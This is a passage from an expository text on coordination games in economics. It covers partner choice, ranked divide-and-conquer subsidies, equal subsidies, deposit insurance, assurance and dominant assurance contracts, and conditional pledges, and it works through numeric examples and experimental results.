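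Gradual growth works only if the small group has something to gain. In the minimum-effort game, two people who choose the highest effort get $1.30 each, the same as they would in a group of 12. In the five-player project, the first two members would lose 3 each, and joining isn't profitable until there are four. A designer could start with four people who trust each other, or find a smaller version of the project that is profitable for two. Otherwise the first members take a loss while they wait for others to join.

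Letting people choose their partners has produced some of the strongest results. Riedl and colleagues used the payoffs of van Huyck and colleagues, but let two players interact only if both wanted to. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their own partners, and fell in proportion if they had fewer partners. Each group played 30 rounds.

When players could not choose their partners, effort quickly fell towards the lowest level in four of the eight eight-player groups. With partner choice, nine out of ten eight-player groups reached the highest effort within ten rounds, and average effort was 6.85 instead of 4. Groups of 24 with partner choice also settled quickly on the highest effort, with everyone interacting with everyone else, while no group of 24 came close without it.

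Players did this by excluding people who contributed little. They dropped a partner 38.5% of the time when that partner had put in less than they had and the least of anyone they interacted with, but less than 1% of the time when the partner had put in at least as much as they had. Excluded low contributors usually asked to be let back in and raised their effort. Just over half of these exclusions reduced the excluder's immediate earnings, but exclusion was rarely needed once everyone chose the highest effort.

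Counting mistakes, the method from the previous section, predicts the lowest effort in these groups with or without partner choice. It assumes that players respond only to their immediate payoffs, so it doesn't account for people who give up money now to change what others do later. Exclusion does change what a low contributor earns, but it requires no outside money. Letting members bargain over the proceeds may have a similar effect. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025) found in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* that bargaining improved coordination, though it also alters the payoffs.

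If there are more candidates than places, people can compete to join. In *Bidding with money or action plans?* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016), candidates propose an effort, and those with the highest proposals get to play the minimum-effort game. Suppose six people compete for four places, and those left out get nothing. If all six proposed effort 1, each would have a two-thirds chance of getting 70 cents, worth 47 cents on average. Someone who proposed 2 instead would be certain of a place and get 60 cents. The same incentive exists at every common effort below 7, while at 7 anyone who proposes less loses their place.

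This argument holds only if the proposals are binding. Sherstyuk and colleagues consistently observed the efficient outcome when they were. When winners could revise their proposals afterwards, only some groups reached it, because winners might not keep to a high proposal. Auctioning the places led to higher efforts than allocating them at random, but people bid too much and often lost money. A designer who can enforce a promised effort should therefore choose members by what they promise to do rather than by what they will pay to take part.

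### How failure lasts, and when a temporary change does too

People usually predict what others will do from what they did last time, so a group that has failed to cooperate expects to fail again. Anyone who cooperates alone loses money and learns to stop.

A temporary change can break this cycle, but the improvement may not last. After their groups had fallen to low efforts, van Huyck and colleagues made effort free for a few rounds. Choosing 7, the highest effort, then carried no risk, and by the fifth round 96% of players chose it. When the experimenters restored the cost of effort, 84% of the same players dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. They had just seen almost everyone choose 7, but that wasn't enough to sustain high effort because the lowest choice in the group determined everyone's payoff.

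The result was very different when payoffs depended on the *median* effort, the middle choice in the group. In a second set of experiments by the same economists, mostly with groups of nine, players did best by staying close to the median, and everyone earned more when the median was higher. Nearly every group settled on its first-round median. Crawford points out that early choices had a strong lasting effect in these games but none in the large minimum-effort groups.

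Minimum-effort and median-effort games differ in how many defectors the good outcome can survive. One person who chooses the lowest effort destroys the good outcome in a minimum-effort group but usually leaves the median unchanged. A temporary push toward cooperation is therefore more likely to last if all-cooperate can survive a few mistakes. The five-player project is in between, because all-cooperate there survives one defector but not two. The same stability can also keep a group in a poor outcome. A median-effort group that began at 4 would keep earning about $1.00 each, although $1.30 was available.

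Announcing a fresh start seems to help only briefly on its own. When Gärtner and colleagues reshuffled their groups, or told people that a final set of rounds was starting, average effort rose and then fell again within a few rounds. People are most willing to take a chance on each other during those rounds, so a group that has been failing would do well to combine its fresh start with another remedy, such as having members commit one at a time where the others can see.

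## Paying players so that all-defect stops being an equilibrium

An outsider with money to spend, such as a government or an employer, can pay players enough to make all-cooperate the only equilibrium, so that the result doesn't depend on what they expect of each other. Economists call this *unique implementation*, and much of their work on it is about finding the cheapest payments that achieve it.

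*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) gives an example with two people who each lose 1 by acting if the other acts too and 2 if the other doesn't, as in the first ditch game. Paying each of them slightly more than 1 to act leaves all-defect in place, because a person who acted alone would still lose almost 1. Paying one of them slightly more than 2 and the other slightly more than 1 removes it, because the first person then gains by acting even alone, and the second can count on the first to act. Ruling out all-defect raises the total payment from about 2 to about 3.

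Only games with strategic complements have this extra cost. Halac shows that if each player's gain from cooperating falls as others join in, the cheapest payments that make all-cooperate an equilibrium also make it the only one. A player who is willing to cooperate when everyone else does is then even more willing when some don't.

### Ranking the players

For larger groups with strategic complements, the cheapest way to guarantee cooperation is *divide and conquer*. The designer puts the players in order and pays each one just enough to make cooperating worthwhile if everyone earlier in the order cooperates and everyone later defects. The players still choose at the same time, so the order affects only the size of their payments.

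In the five-player project, the gains from joining when zero to four others have joined are −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Player 1 needs a payment of slightly more than 5 to join alone. Player 2 needs slightly more than 3 to join player 1, and player 3 needs slightly more than 1 to join them both. Players 4 and 5 need nothing. The payments total slightly more than 9, whereas making cooperation dominant for everyone takes more than 25.

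The outsider can reduce the cost further by charging the last two players to take part. Player 4 gains 1 by joining three others and player 5 gains 3 by joining four, so each will still join if the fee is slightly less than that gain. The net cost falls to about 5.

| Scheme (amounts to be slightly exceeded) | Payments to players 1 to 5 | Total cost | Is all-defect still an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
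| Cooperation dominant for everyone | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | no |
| Ranked payments | 5, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 9 | no |
| Ranked payments with fees | 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 | 5 | no |
| Equal subsidy | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | yes |

With fees, the five players end up with about 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, although they are identical and all do the same thing. Player 5 gains almost nothing from a project that produces 15.

No cheaper set of payments for individual cooperation gives the same guarantee. If nobody is willing to join alone, all-defect is an equilibrium, so somebody has to receive at least 5. If nobody is willing to join second, having just one cooperator can be an equilibrium, so another player has to receive at least 3, and so on. Halac attributes the general result to a 2003 paper by Ilya Segal. When the players are identical, the order is arbitrary, but the payments still have to differ.

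The same thing happens inside firms that can't observe effort and can only pay bonuses when a project succeeds. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, shows that the cheapest scheme may reward identical workers differently for identical effort. It has to give every worker a different reward exactly when the technology has increasing returns to scale. Negligible differences between workers can also lead to large differences in pay.

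Threats can also follow a ranking, as in a field experiment on tax enforcement that Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang ran in Peru. Suppose ten people each owe 100 in tax, and the tax office can pursue only one defaulter, who then loses 300. If all ten default and the office picks one at random, each expects to lose only 30, so nobody pays. Now suppose the office publishes a list and promises to pursue the first person on it who hasn't paid. The person at the top is certain to be caught, so they pay. The second person would then be the one pursued, so they pay too, and so on down the list. Universal default is no longer an equilibrium, even though the office has the same staff and the penalty is unchanged.

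### Whom to rank first

When players differ, the order in which they are ranked affects the total cost. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) studies projects in which each participant cares about who else takes part. Suppose a national chain and a small shop could each earn 10 elsewhere. In a new mall, the shop would gain 6 from the chain's customers, while the chain would gain only 1 from the shop's. If the landlord ranks the chain first, he pays the chain 10 and the shop 4, for a total of 14. If he ranks the shop first, he pays the shop 10 and the chain 9, for a total of 19.

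The general rule is to compare the players in pairs and, in each pair, put the one who benefits less from the other's presence first. Bernstein and Winter describe this as a tournament in which one player "beats" another if the second needs the first more than the first needs the second. The comparisons can form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No order then suits every pair, and the designer has to find the one with the smallest total loss across the pairs. The guarantee is cheapest when the benefits are lopsided, because the player who gains more can come later.

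Real malls seem to follow this pattern. Bernstein and Winter cite a study by Gould and others in which the large anchor stores occupied over 58% of the leasable space but paid only 10% of the rent. But a landlord might charge anchor stores less simply because they bring in customers, so we can't conclude from these figures that landlords were trying to rule out an empty mall.

Similarly, under fairly general conditions, the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone invests is to pay higher rates to larger investors. In one of Halac's examples, one investor has 1 unit of capital and another has 2. A safe asset returns 10%, and the project's chance of success is one third for each unit invested. The firm pays a return only if the project succeeds. The large investor needs 15% to invest alone, and the small investor then needs only 10%, so the firm promises returns of 0.4 units in total. If the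 firm instead starts with the small investor, that investor needs 30% to invest alone, the large investor then needs 10%, and the total is 0.5 units.

*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan 2025) gives a simple ranking of players for games with a *weighted potential*. This is a potential function like the one in the section on prediction, except that a player's gain from switching equals the change in the potential multiplied by that player's weight, so players with larger weights have more at stake.

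Suppose player A loses 2 by cooperating alone and gains 1 by cooperating with player B. B has three times as much at stake, so it loses 6 or gains 3. If the outsider starts with A, it pays A about 2 and can charge B almost 3. If it starts with B, it pays B about 6 and can charge A only about 1. Chan's rule is to start with the player who has the smallest weight. For a public good, this means starting with the people who value it least, however important their contributions are. In a network, the ranking depends on how much people value its benefits relative to how much they matter to those they are linked to. Surprisingly, it doesn't depend on how many links they have.

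### An equal subsidy at the same price

The last row of the table for the five-player project shows an alternative, an equal subsidy slightly above 1. This is enough to make all-cooperate the predicted outcome in a global game, and it costs the same as ranked payments with fees. In general, an equal subsidy has to offset the average gain from cooperating, whereas ranked payments offset each gain separately, so the totals are equal when the players are identical.

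Heijmans derives the equal subsidy for two players who are each deciding whether to join a project. Joining costs a player c and brings a benefit b only if both join. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out expects a benefit of b/2. If staying out is worth nothing, a subsidy of c − b/2 is just enough to make joining worthwhile. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 6, the subsidy is 1 each, or 2 in total. Ranked payments would give one player the full 4 and the other nothing, since the second player gains 2 by joining the first. Ranked payments cost the same as the equal subsidy only if the outsider can charge the second player that 2.

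Heijmans argues that a small subsidy works because making joining more attractive to one player gives the other more reason to join, which in turn encourages the first. This requires everyone to know about all the subsidies.

Economists disagree about whether a designer's payments must work even in the worst equilibrium. Segal, Winter and Halac look for payments that do. The equal subsidy in the five-player project fails this standard because a lone cooperator still loses almost 4. If all players know the payoffs and expect the others to defect, they all defect. Heijmans replies that such expectations can support an equilibrium only if everyone knows the payoffs exactly, which players in a global game don't.

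Chan's main result is that, in the games Chan studies, an outsider who is free to set unequal payments and fees does best with the weight-ranked scheme, whether they expect players to choose the equilibrium with the highest potential or anything worse. An outsider who doesn't know how pessimistic to be can therefore rank the players and get the guarantee at no extra cost. If fees are impossible, the guarantee raises the cost, from 5 to 9 in the project.

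The equal subsidy's main theoretical advantage is that it treats people equally. Heijmans (2024), in *Equity and Efficiency*, constructs an equal subsidy whose cost approaches that of the best unequal scheme as uncertainty about payoffs disappears. If both schemes cost about the same, the choice depends on how people respond to them.

### What happened when experimenters paid

Heijmans and Suetens (2025), in *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, tested divide-and-conquer subsidies against subsidies that make the efficient equilibrium risk dominant. The cheapest version of each cost the same in total but divided the money differently. The risk-dominance subsidies either increased coordination more or achieved it at a lower cost.

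The ditch game suggests a reason. Suppose the parish pays one neighbour 2.1 for digging and the other 1.1. The second neighbour gains 0.1 from digging if the first digs and loses 0.9 if the first doesn't, so they need to be more than 90% sure that the first will dig. If the parish instead pays each of them 1.6, which costs the same, each needs to be only 40% sure that the other will dig, although all-defect remains an equilibrium. Divide and conquer removes all-defect only if people trust each other to take a dominant action, even when they would lose a lot by being wrong.

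That trust isn't always justified. In the airline-security game of Gong and colleagues, two of the six players received a subsidy of 22 towards buying protection, which cost 32. Buying then gave them more expected money whatever the others did, but they bought protection only 91% of the time.

Gong and colleagues ran this experiment with 288 people in 48 groups. Some groups faced a random loss, while others paid the expected loss each round. Each group played 20 rounds, and the groups that had received the subsidy then played another 20 without it.

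| Share of choices to buy protection | Never subsidised | With the subsidy | After the subsidy ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain losses | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| Random losses | 71% | 79% | 79% |

The first two columns show the first 20 rounds. The averages don't show how differently the groups ended up. With random losses, 6 of 12 subsidised groups averaged at least five buyers over the last five rounds, compared with 2 of 10 unsubsidised groups. With certain losses, the subsidy prevented most complete failures, but only 5 of 13 subsidised groups reached that level, compared with 7 of 13 unsubsidised groups.

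So many groups may have stalled because the subsidy was too small. Once the two subsidised players buy, each of the other four still expects to lose 12 by joining them. It is therefore an equilibrium for exactly two players to buy, so the scheme stopped after the first two steps of divide and conquer. Completing it would have taken payments totalling about 54 if everyone bought, but the experimenters offered 44. A total of slightly more than 46, split equally among all six players, would have made universal buying the outcome that global games predict.

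The type of loss also affected what happened after the subsidy ended. With certain losses, cooperation fell back and groups again split between success and failure. In a survey afterwards, 43% of players in that version said a lower cost was the only reason to buy, compared with 22% in the random version, where most saw buying as the safer option. Gong and colleagues suggest that the subsidy crowded out other reasons to cooperate. A designer who wants a temporary payment to have a lasting effect should probably make sure people see some other benefit in cooperating before the money stops.

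Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, earlier compared an equal subsidy with a concentrated one in a similar game with 95 students. In groups of seven, halving everyone's cost of protection from 4 cents to 2 raised the share who bought it by about 26 percentage points. The concentrated subsidy gave two of the seven free protection, which Shafran simulated by having five people play as if two others were already protected. The share of buyers among the five rose by only 6 to 9 points, which may have been chance.

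Per dollar of subsidy, the two schemes were about equally effective, with 50 purchases for the equal subsidy and 52 for the concentrated one, counting the two free ones. But this wasn't a full test of divide and conquer either, because after two people got free protection, nobody buying was still an equilibrium among the other five, and it was also the outcome that global games predict. Halving everyone's cost reversed that prediction. Together with the results of Heijmans and Suetens, these experiments suggest that a designer with a limited budget should spread the money unless it is enough to complete the whole ranking.

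### Avoiding unequal pay or extra cost

Employers may have other options if they control what workers know about each other's contracts. Suppose two workers each have one task, and a project succeeds only if both tasks are completed. Working costs 200 and completes a task for certain. A worker who shirks still has a one-third chance of completing their task. The firm can't see who worked, so it pays bonuses only if the project succeeds.

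If the other worker works, working raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 1, and a bonus above 300 makes it worthwhile. If the other shirks, working raises the chance only from 1/9 to 1/3, and the bonus must exceed 900. With public contracts, a firm that wants to guarantee effort from both must offer one worker a bonus slightly above 900 and the other a bonus slightly above 300.

Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, show that the firm can do better by making private offers. A worker who thinks there is an even chance that the other will work needs a bonus of only 450, well below the average of 300 and 900. To create such beliefs, the firm could announce that it will choose one of three pairs of offers at random, each slightly above these amounts:

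- 900 for worker 1 and 450 for worker 2;
- 450 for each;
- 450 for worker 1 and 300 for worker 2.

Each worker sees only their own offer. Worker 1 works if offered 900. Worker 2, if offered 450, thinks there is an even chance that worker 1 was offered 900, and so works. Worker 1 is therefore willing to work for 450, which makes worker 2 willing to work for 300. The average cost is 1,000 instead of 1,200. With more steps of this kind, the firm can bring the cost close to 900, with both workers almost always receiving about 450.

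This removes nearly all the inequality, but it depends on secrecy. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove their terms to each other, the firm can do no better than with public contracts. They suggest this may help explain why many employers discourage staff from discussing pay. The saving also depends on paying for success. If the firm could pay directly for effort, as in the ditch game, uncertain ranks would equalise the payments but wouldn't reduce the total.

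*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) proposes a scheme with no secrecy, using the same numbers. Before anyone works, worker 1 publicly chooses between "collaborate" and "monopolize". If worker 1 chooses "collaborate", each worker gets a bonus of 303 on success. If worker 1 chooses "monopolize", the bonus on success is 906 for worker 1 and nothing for worker 2, who therefore shirks.

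Worker 1 expects 906/3 − 200 = 102 from monopolizing and working, but at most 303/3 = 101 from collaborating and then shirking. Collaborating therefore makes sense only if worker 1 intends to work. Worker 2 can infer this and works too, which gives each of them 103. Worker 1 can foresee this and so collaborates.

| Scheme | Bonuses on success | Total | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no guarantee | 300 each | 600 | both workers expecting effort |
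| Public and ranked | 900 and 300 | 1,200 | each trusting the other to take a dominant action |
| Private, uncertain rank | about 450 each | about 900 | workers being unable to prove their terms |
| Public choice of contract | 300 each | 600 | workers drawing the right inference from the choice |

Yuan's scheme is the cheapest guarantee, but it relies on a stricter definition of equilibrium than subgame perfection. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, worker 1 still monopolizes because both workers would shirk after "collaborate". Yuan rules this out by repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies. When Charness and colleagues tested a similar look-ahead argument, for players who set their own transfers, pairs with suitable offers often failed to cooperate. The margins are also tiny. If worker 1's effort costs 202 instead of 200, monopolizing is worth less than 101 and the inference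 no longer holds. Bonuses of 330 and 960 would widen the margin to 10 on each side, at a total cost of 660.

A payment could also depend directly on what the other players do. Chan notes that such contracts usually make it easy to guarantee the wanted outcome. They seem to be rare in some markets, though. According to Bernstein and Winter, Gould's data on more than 2,500 mall stores show no sign of contracts that depend on which other stores take part. The next section covers promises that pay only if the others fail to cooperate.

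### How the payments can fail

Ranked payments depend on everyone believing that the published contracts are the real ones. In the five-player project, player 1 gains 3 without any payment if everyone else joins, so an outsider confident of success has little reason to pay the extra 5. The outsider might secretly offer player 1 first place on condition that player 1 hands the money back. Player 1 might well agree, since the alternative could be last place and a fee of almost 3. But if player 2 suspects such a deal, they can't be sure that player 1 would join alone, and the guarantee fails at the first step. The scheme is safer where courts won't enforce undisclosed side agreements, because player 1 could then keep the money.

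Misjudged payoffs can break the ranking at any step. Suppose the outsider pays 5.1, 3.1 and 1.1 to the first three players, but player 1's cost of joining is 5.4 instead of 5. Player 1 then loses 0.3 by joining alone, and all-defect is an equilibrium again. The same mistake about player 2 creates an equilibrium with only one cooperator, while the same mistake about player 5 does no harm. An equal subsidy of 1.1 each would survive this mistake. It is less sensitive to errors about individual players because only the total of those errors affects the potential of all-cooperate. An outsider who prefers the ranking should add a margin where it is needed, such as an extra 0.5 for each of the first three players, which costs only 1.5 in total.

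Sometimes the outsider can't pay everyone. In the first ditch game, if the parish can't pay one neighbour, no payment to the other will produce all-cooperate, because the unpaid neighbour gains by staying home whatever the other does. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, finds that the need to guarantee an outcome can then raise costs even without strategic complements. Suppose a government subsidises a domestic firm but can't tax its foreign rival, and each firm wants to produce less when the other produces more. A subsidy that is just large enough if the domestic firm expects its rival to cut back is too small if it expects the rival to maintain output. The government therefore has to pay more, and Li shows that it will usually settle for a less ambitious target.

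The most serious failure is when the payments establish the wrong outcome. Suppose two firms each get 6 if both adopt standard A, 4 if both adopt standard B, and nothing if they differ. A government guarantees A by paying one firm 4.1 to adopt it. If B later turns out to be worth 8 to each firm, both would do better with B, but the subsidy keeps A risk dominant when B would otherwise be.

Because of this danger, Heijmans argues for moderate subsidies when the designer doesn't yet know which outcome is best, and cites two histories by Robin Cowan and a co-author. Light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power largely because Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy preferred them, although later evidence favoured two rival designs he knew about. Policies from the 1930s and 1940s similarly left agriculture relying on pesticides, even though a better method of pest control already existed.

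## Guarantees, refunds and conditional pledges

Subsidies for cooperating usually cost money even when everyone cooperates. A guarantee can avoid this cost by promising to compensate cooperators only if too few others join. If the players believe the promise, it can remove the all-defect equilibrium without the guarantor paying anything.

### Promising that no cooperator will lose

Suppose an outsider guarantees that anyone who joins the five-player project will end up at least 0.5 ahead.

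| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cooperating, no guarantee | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Payment to each cooperator | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from cooperating, with guarantee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Outsider's total bill | 5.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating is now dominant, so all five players join and the outsider pays nothing. The outsider's largest possible payment is 7, owed if exactly two players join. Ranked payments, by contrast, cost at least 5 when everyone cooperates.

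The guarantee has to apply at every number of cooperators up to the critical mass. If it stopped earlier, it would leave an equilibrium with too few cooperators, as the reward paid only to a lone cooperator does.

The outsider must also be able to pay, and the players must believe that it can. A player who expects nobody else to join gives up 5 for a promised 5.5, so they need to be more than 91% sure of being paid. If everyone knows that the outsider has only 5.8, it can pay one cooperator in full, but two would get 2.9 each, and each would be 0.1 worse off than by defecting. One player cooperating alone is then an equilibrium, and the outsider has to pay 5.5 for a project that has failed.

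*The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) uses a similar guarantee to encourage people to switch to renewable energy, which costs each user less when more people use it. The government pays each adopter the difference between their actual cost and what it would be if everyone adopted. Heijmans compares this *network subsidy* to insurance and shows that the government could even tax adopters without discouraging them.

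In the five-player project, a network subsidy would raise every cooperator's gain to 3. If the outsider also charged each cooperator a fee of 2.5, each would still gain 0.5 whatever the others did. The outsider would collect 12.5 in fees if everyone joined, and could still owe at most 7.

Heijmans also designs a version in which taxes always cover the outsider's payments. In the project, if only two players joined, the outsider could cover the bill of 7 by charging the three who didn't about 2.33 each. This makes the guarantee easier to believe, but usually only a government or similar authority can charge people who never signed anything.

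A guarantee that compensates anyone who cooperates alone removes fear but not greed. In the first ditch game, where fear is 2 and greed is 1, if the parish promises a lone digger 2.1, one neighbour digs, the other stays home, and the parish has to pay. Adding a bond of 1.1 removes greed. The parish then needs to promise a lone digger only 1 to make digging dominant, and it pays nothing if both dig. Heijmans similarly adds a carbon tax when full adoption would not be an equilibrium without one.

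### Bank runs and new networks

Deposit insurance works the same way. Suppose two people have each deposited 100 in a bank, which has lent the money out. The loans will bring in 240 if the bank waits, but it can sell them early for only half that. If both depositors wait, they get 120 each. If both withdraw, they get 60 each. If only one withdraws, that person gets 100 and the other gets 40. So waiting is better only if the other person waits too.

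If an insurer promises at least 101 to anyone who waits, waiting becomes dominant and the insurer pays nothing. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) cites a 1983 model by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig in which a promise to repay depositors in full prevents the run that would have made repayment necessary. Also in 1983, Dybvig and Chester Spatt applied the idea to technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, with a promise to compensate early adopters if too few others follow.

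### Refunding pledges

Protecting people costs less before they have done any work. In an *assurance contract*, people pledge to contribute, and the pledges take effect only if the total reaches a threshold. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back or never has to start work.

Tabarrok explains this with a town that needs a dike. The dike is useless unless it reaches six feet.

| Your payoff | Others decline | Others contribute |
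|---|---|---|
| No contract: you contribute | −100 | 900 |
| No contract: you decline | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts if enough people sign: you sign | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts if enough people sign: you decline | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs: you sign | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs: you decline | 0 | 0 |

The refund removes the loss of 100, but people can still gain by leaving the work to others. If the dike is built only when everyone signs, that gain disappears and all-sign becomes an equilibrium. Any outcome in which at least two people decline, including all-decline, is also an equilibrium, because no one can get the dike built by changing only their own choice. With 25 people, there are more than 33 million equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one of them.

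These bad equilibria are weak, but if signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, the only equilibria left are all-sign and all-decline, and both are strict.

Experiments show that refunds help but don't solve the whole problem. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, put students in groups of ten and gave each student 10 tokens a round. If the group contributed enough, everyone received a reward. The table shows the sessions in which a group needed 75 tokens. Each session lasted 25 rounds.

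| Reward for each player | Average contributed in last five rounds, no refund | Same, with refund | Times threshold reached, no refund | Same, with refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 74 and 66 (two groups) | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 22.5 | 31 | 72 | 0 | 10 |
| 32.5 | 4 | 76 | 4 | 9 |

Contributions fell far below the threshold without a refund but stayed close to it with one, though often just short, especially when the reward was small. A refund makes it safe to offer something, but each player still hopes to offer a little less than their share and let the others make up the difference. Each condition had only one or two groups, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the difference in contributions is very large.

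Refunds had less effect in a real fundraising campaign. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households in Florida, asking each group of 500 to help buy a $3,000 computer for a university research centre. Promising refunds raised total donations by 21%, but a single $250 gift accounts for almost half of that increase. The share of households that gave anything hardly changed.

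Seed money had a much larger effect. When the university said it already had 67% of the cost instead of 10%, donations rose nearly sixfold. In theory, seed money can remove the equilibrium in which nobody gives, because it leaves donors less to raise.

Refunds also matter less when contributions do some good even if the total falls short of the threshold. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, tested a game of this kind, and almost all groups reached the threshold. Automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly, and refunds that people could choose to take afterwards worked relatively poorly.

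Most crowdfunding websites already use assurance contracts, collecting pledges only if a project reaches its target. Ansink, Koetse and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdfunding public goods*, note that up to half of the projects sometimes fail anyway. Donors may hold back, hoping others will pay more, or spread their money over too many projects.

### Adding a bonus for failure

Tabarrok proposed paying people who sign a contract that then fails. In his *dominant assurance contract*, an entrepreneur offers to produce something worth V to each of N people. The contract succeeds if at least K of them accept.

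| Number who accept | Payoff from accepting | Payoff from declining |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than K | F, the bonus for failure | 0 |
| K or more | V − S, where S is the price | V |

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which the good is worth $100 to each person and the price is $80. Suppose there are ten people, the bonus is $5, and the contract needs all ten. A person who accepts gets $20 if the other nine accept and $5 if any of them declines. A person who declines gets nothing. Accepting is therefore dominant, so all ten accept and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus.

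The bonus can be very small, as long as it covers the trouble of signing. In the five-player project, a contract that needs at least four signers and pays a bonus of 0.5 if too few sign gives each signer the same gains as the guarantee did. But because nobody starts work until enough people have signed, the outsider could owe at most 1.5 instead of 7.

The entrepreneur can deposit the bonus money in advance, so that nobody has to trust a promise. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* describes a road that needs all ten villagers to contribute. The entrepreneur deposits $20, which the signers share if anyone refuses. Signing costs each villager $1 of effort. The smallest bonus is about $2.22 each, when nine sign, so signing is worthwhile whatever the others do. A deposit of less than $9 would be too small, because nine signers would get less than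 $1 each.

Requiring everyone to sign is rarely practical in a large group, because one stubborn or absent person can stop the project. If the contract with the $80 price requires only eight of the ten people to accept, all-decline is still not an equilibrium, because anyone can earn the bonus by accepting. All-accept isn't an equilibrium either, because a person who declines while the other nine accept gets the good for free and gains $100 instead of $20. In each pure equilibrium exactly eight people accept, and there are 45 ways to choose them.

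Tabarrok points out that this free-riding disappears if the entrepreneur can exclude people who don't pay, as with a toll bridge. Accepting is then a dominant strategy at any threshold.

If the entrepreneur can't exclude non-payers from the good, people have to guess who will pay. Suppose three people each value a good at 100, and at least two must agree to pay 80 each for the contract to succeed. In the equilibrium where all three randomise in the same way, each accepts with probability one third without a bonus, and the contract succeeds 26% of the time. A bonus of 20 raises these figures to about 45% and 42%, so the contract still fails more often than not.

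Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on the blog Tabarrok co-writes, reports an experiment with similar incentives. A buyer needed several owners to sell, and owners who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for failed sales had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

### Do the bonuses pay for themselves?

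People can often choose how much to pledge, so a bonus can be proportional to the pledge. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, explain that in equilibrium the group always provides the good if the bonuses total no more than the good's net value. Suppose the bonus is 20% of your pledge and the project is worth 60 to you. With a pledge of 50, you gain 10 if the project is completed and get a bonus of 10 if it fails, so you would rather it failed than pay more than 50.

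A larger bonus is not always safer. If the bonus pool is larger than the project's net value, no division of the cost makes everyone prefer success. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) reports that no pure equilibrium exists in that case.

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested 20% refund bonuses on groups of ten students. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student. The students had two minutes to pledge and could see each other's pledges. In one version, only pledges made in the first minute earned a bonus.

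| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Early bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| One person could profitably have paid the rest | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Median time at which this happened | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average bonus paid per project | 0 | 21 | 13 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |

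The bonuses reduced the number of projects that failed because hardly anyone contributed. But many projects still failed even though a single student could have gained by completing them. When a bonus was available until the end, students tended to wait for someone else to pay, and sometimes waited too long. The early bonus gave them more time to finish the project.

The fundraiser had to pay these bonuses for at least a third of the projects in this experiment, although in theory they are never paid. The early bonus roughly paid for itself because more projects succeeded, while the bonus available at any time cost the fundraiser most of their profit. An early bonus of 10% was less effective, with 49% of projects funded. A designer should therefore budget for failures and set an early deadline for the bonus.

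Uncertainty about what people want is a harder problem. Tabarrok's original paper on dominant assurance contracts sets this problem aside and deals mainly with getting people to contribute. When he does allow for private values, the contract performs much less well. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) still presents refund bonuses as a challenge to Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that people would understate how much they value a public good.

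In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the most profitable contract needs about half of them to accept, and it fails half the time. His formula implies that profit grows only with the square root of the number of people, although he suggests that it grows in proportion to that number. The expected profit is about 2 from 100 people, who value the good at 50 in total, and about 20 from 10,000 people, who value it at 5,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts won't raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

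### "I will if you will"

People can also protect themselves by making their promises conditional on what others do. Whether this removes the all-defect equilibrium depends on how the promises interact.

Suppose each neighbour in the first ditch game gives a lawyer one of three binding instructions. The table shows your payoff.

| Your instruction | Neighbour: always dig | Neighbour: dig if you do | Neighbour: never dig |
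|---|---|---|---|
| Always dig | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dig if the neighbour does | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Never dig | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If both neighbours choose the conditional instruction, it is satisfied whether both dig or neither does. The payoffs in the table are based on the assumption that the lawyer then has them both dig. Both choosing the conditional instruction is an equilibrium, even though the original game is a prisoner's dilemma. But both choosing "never dig" is an equilibrium too, because a neighbour who switches to the conditional instruction still gets 2.

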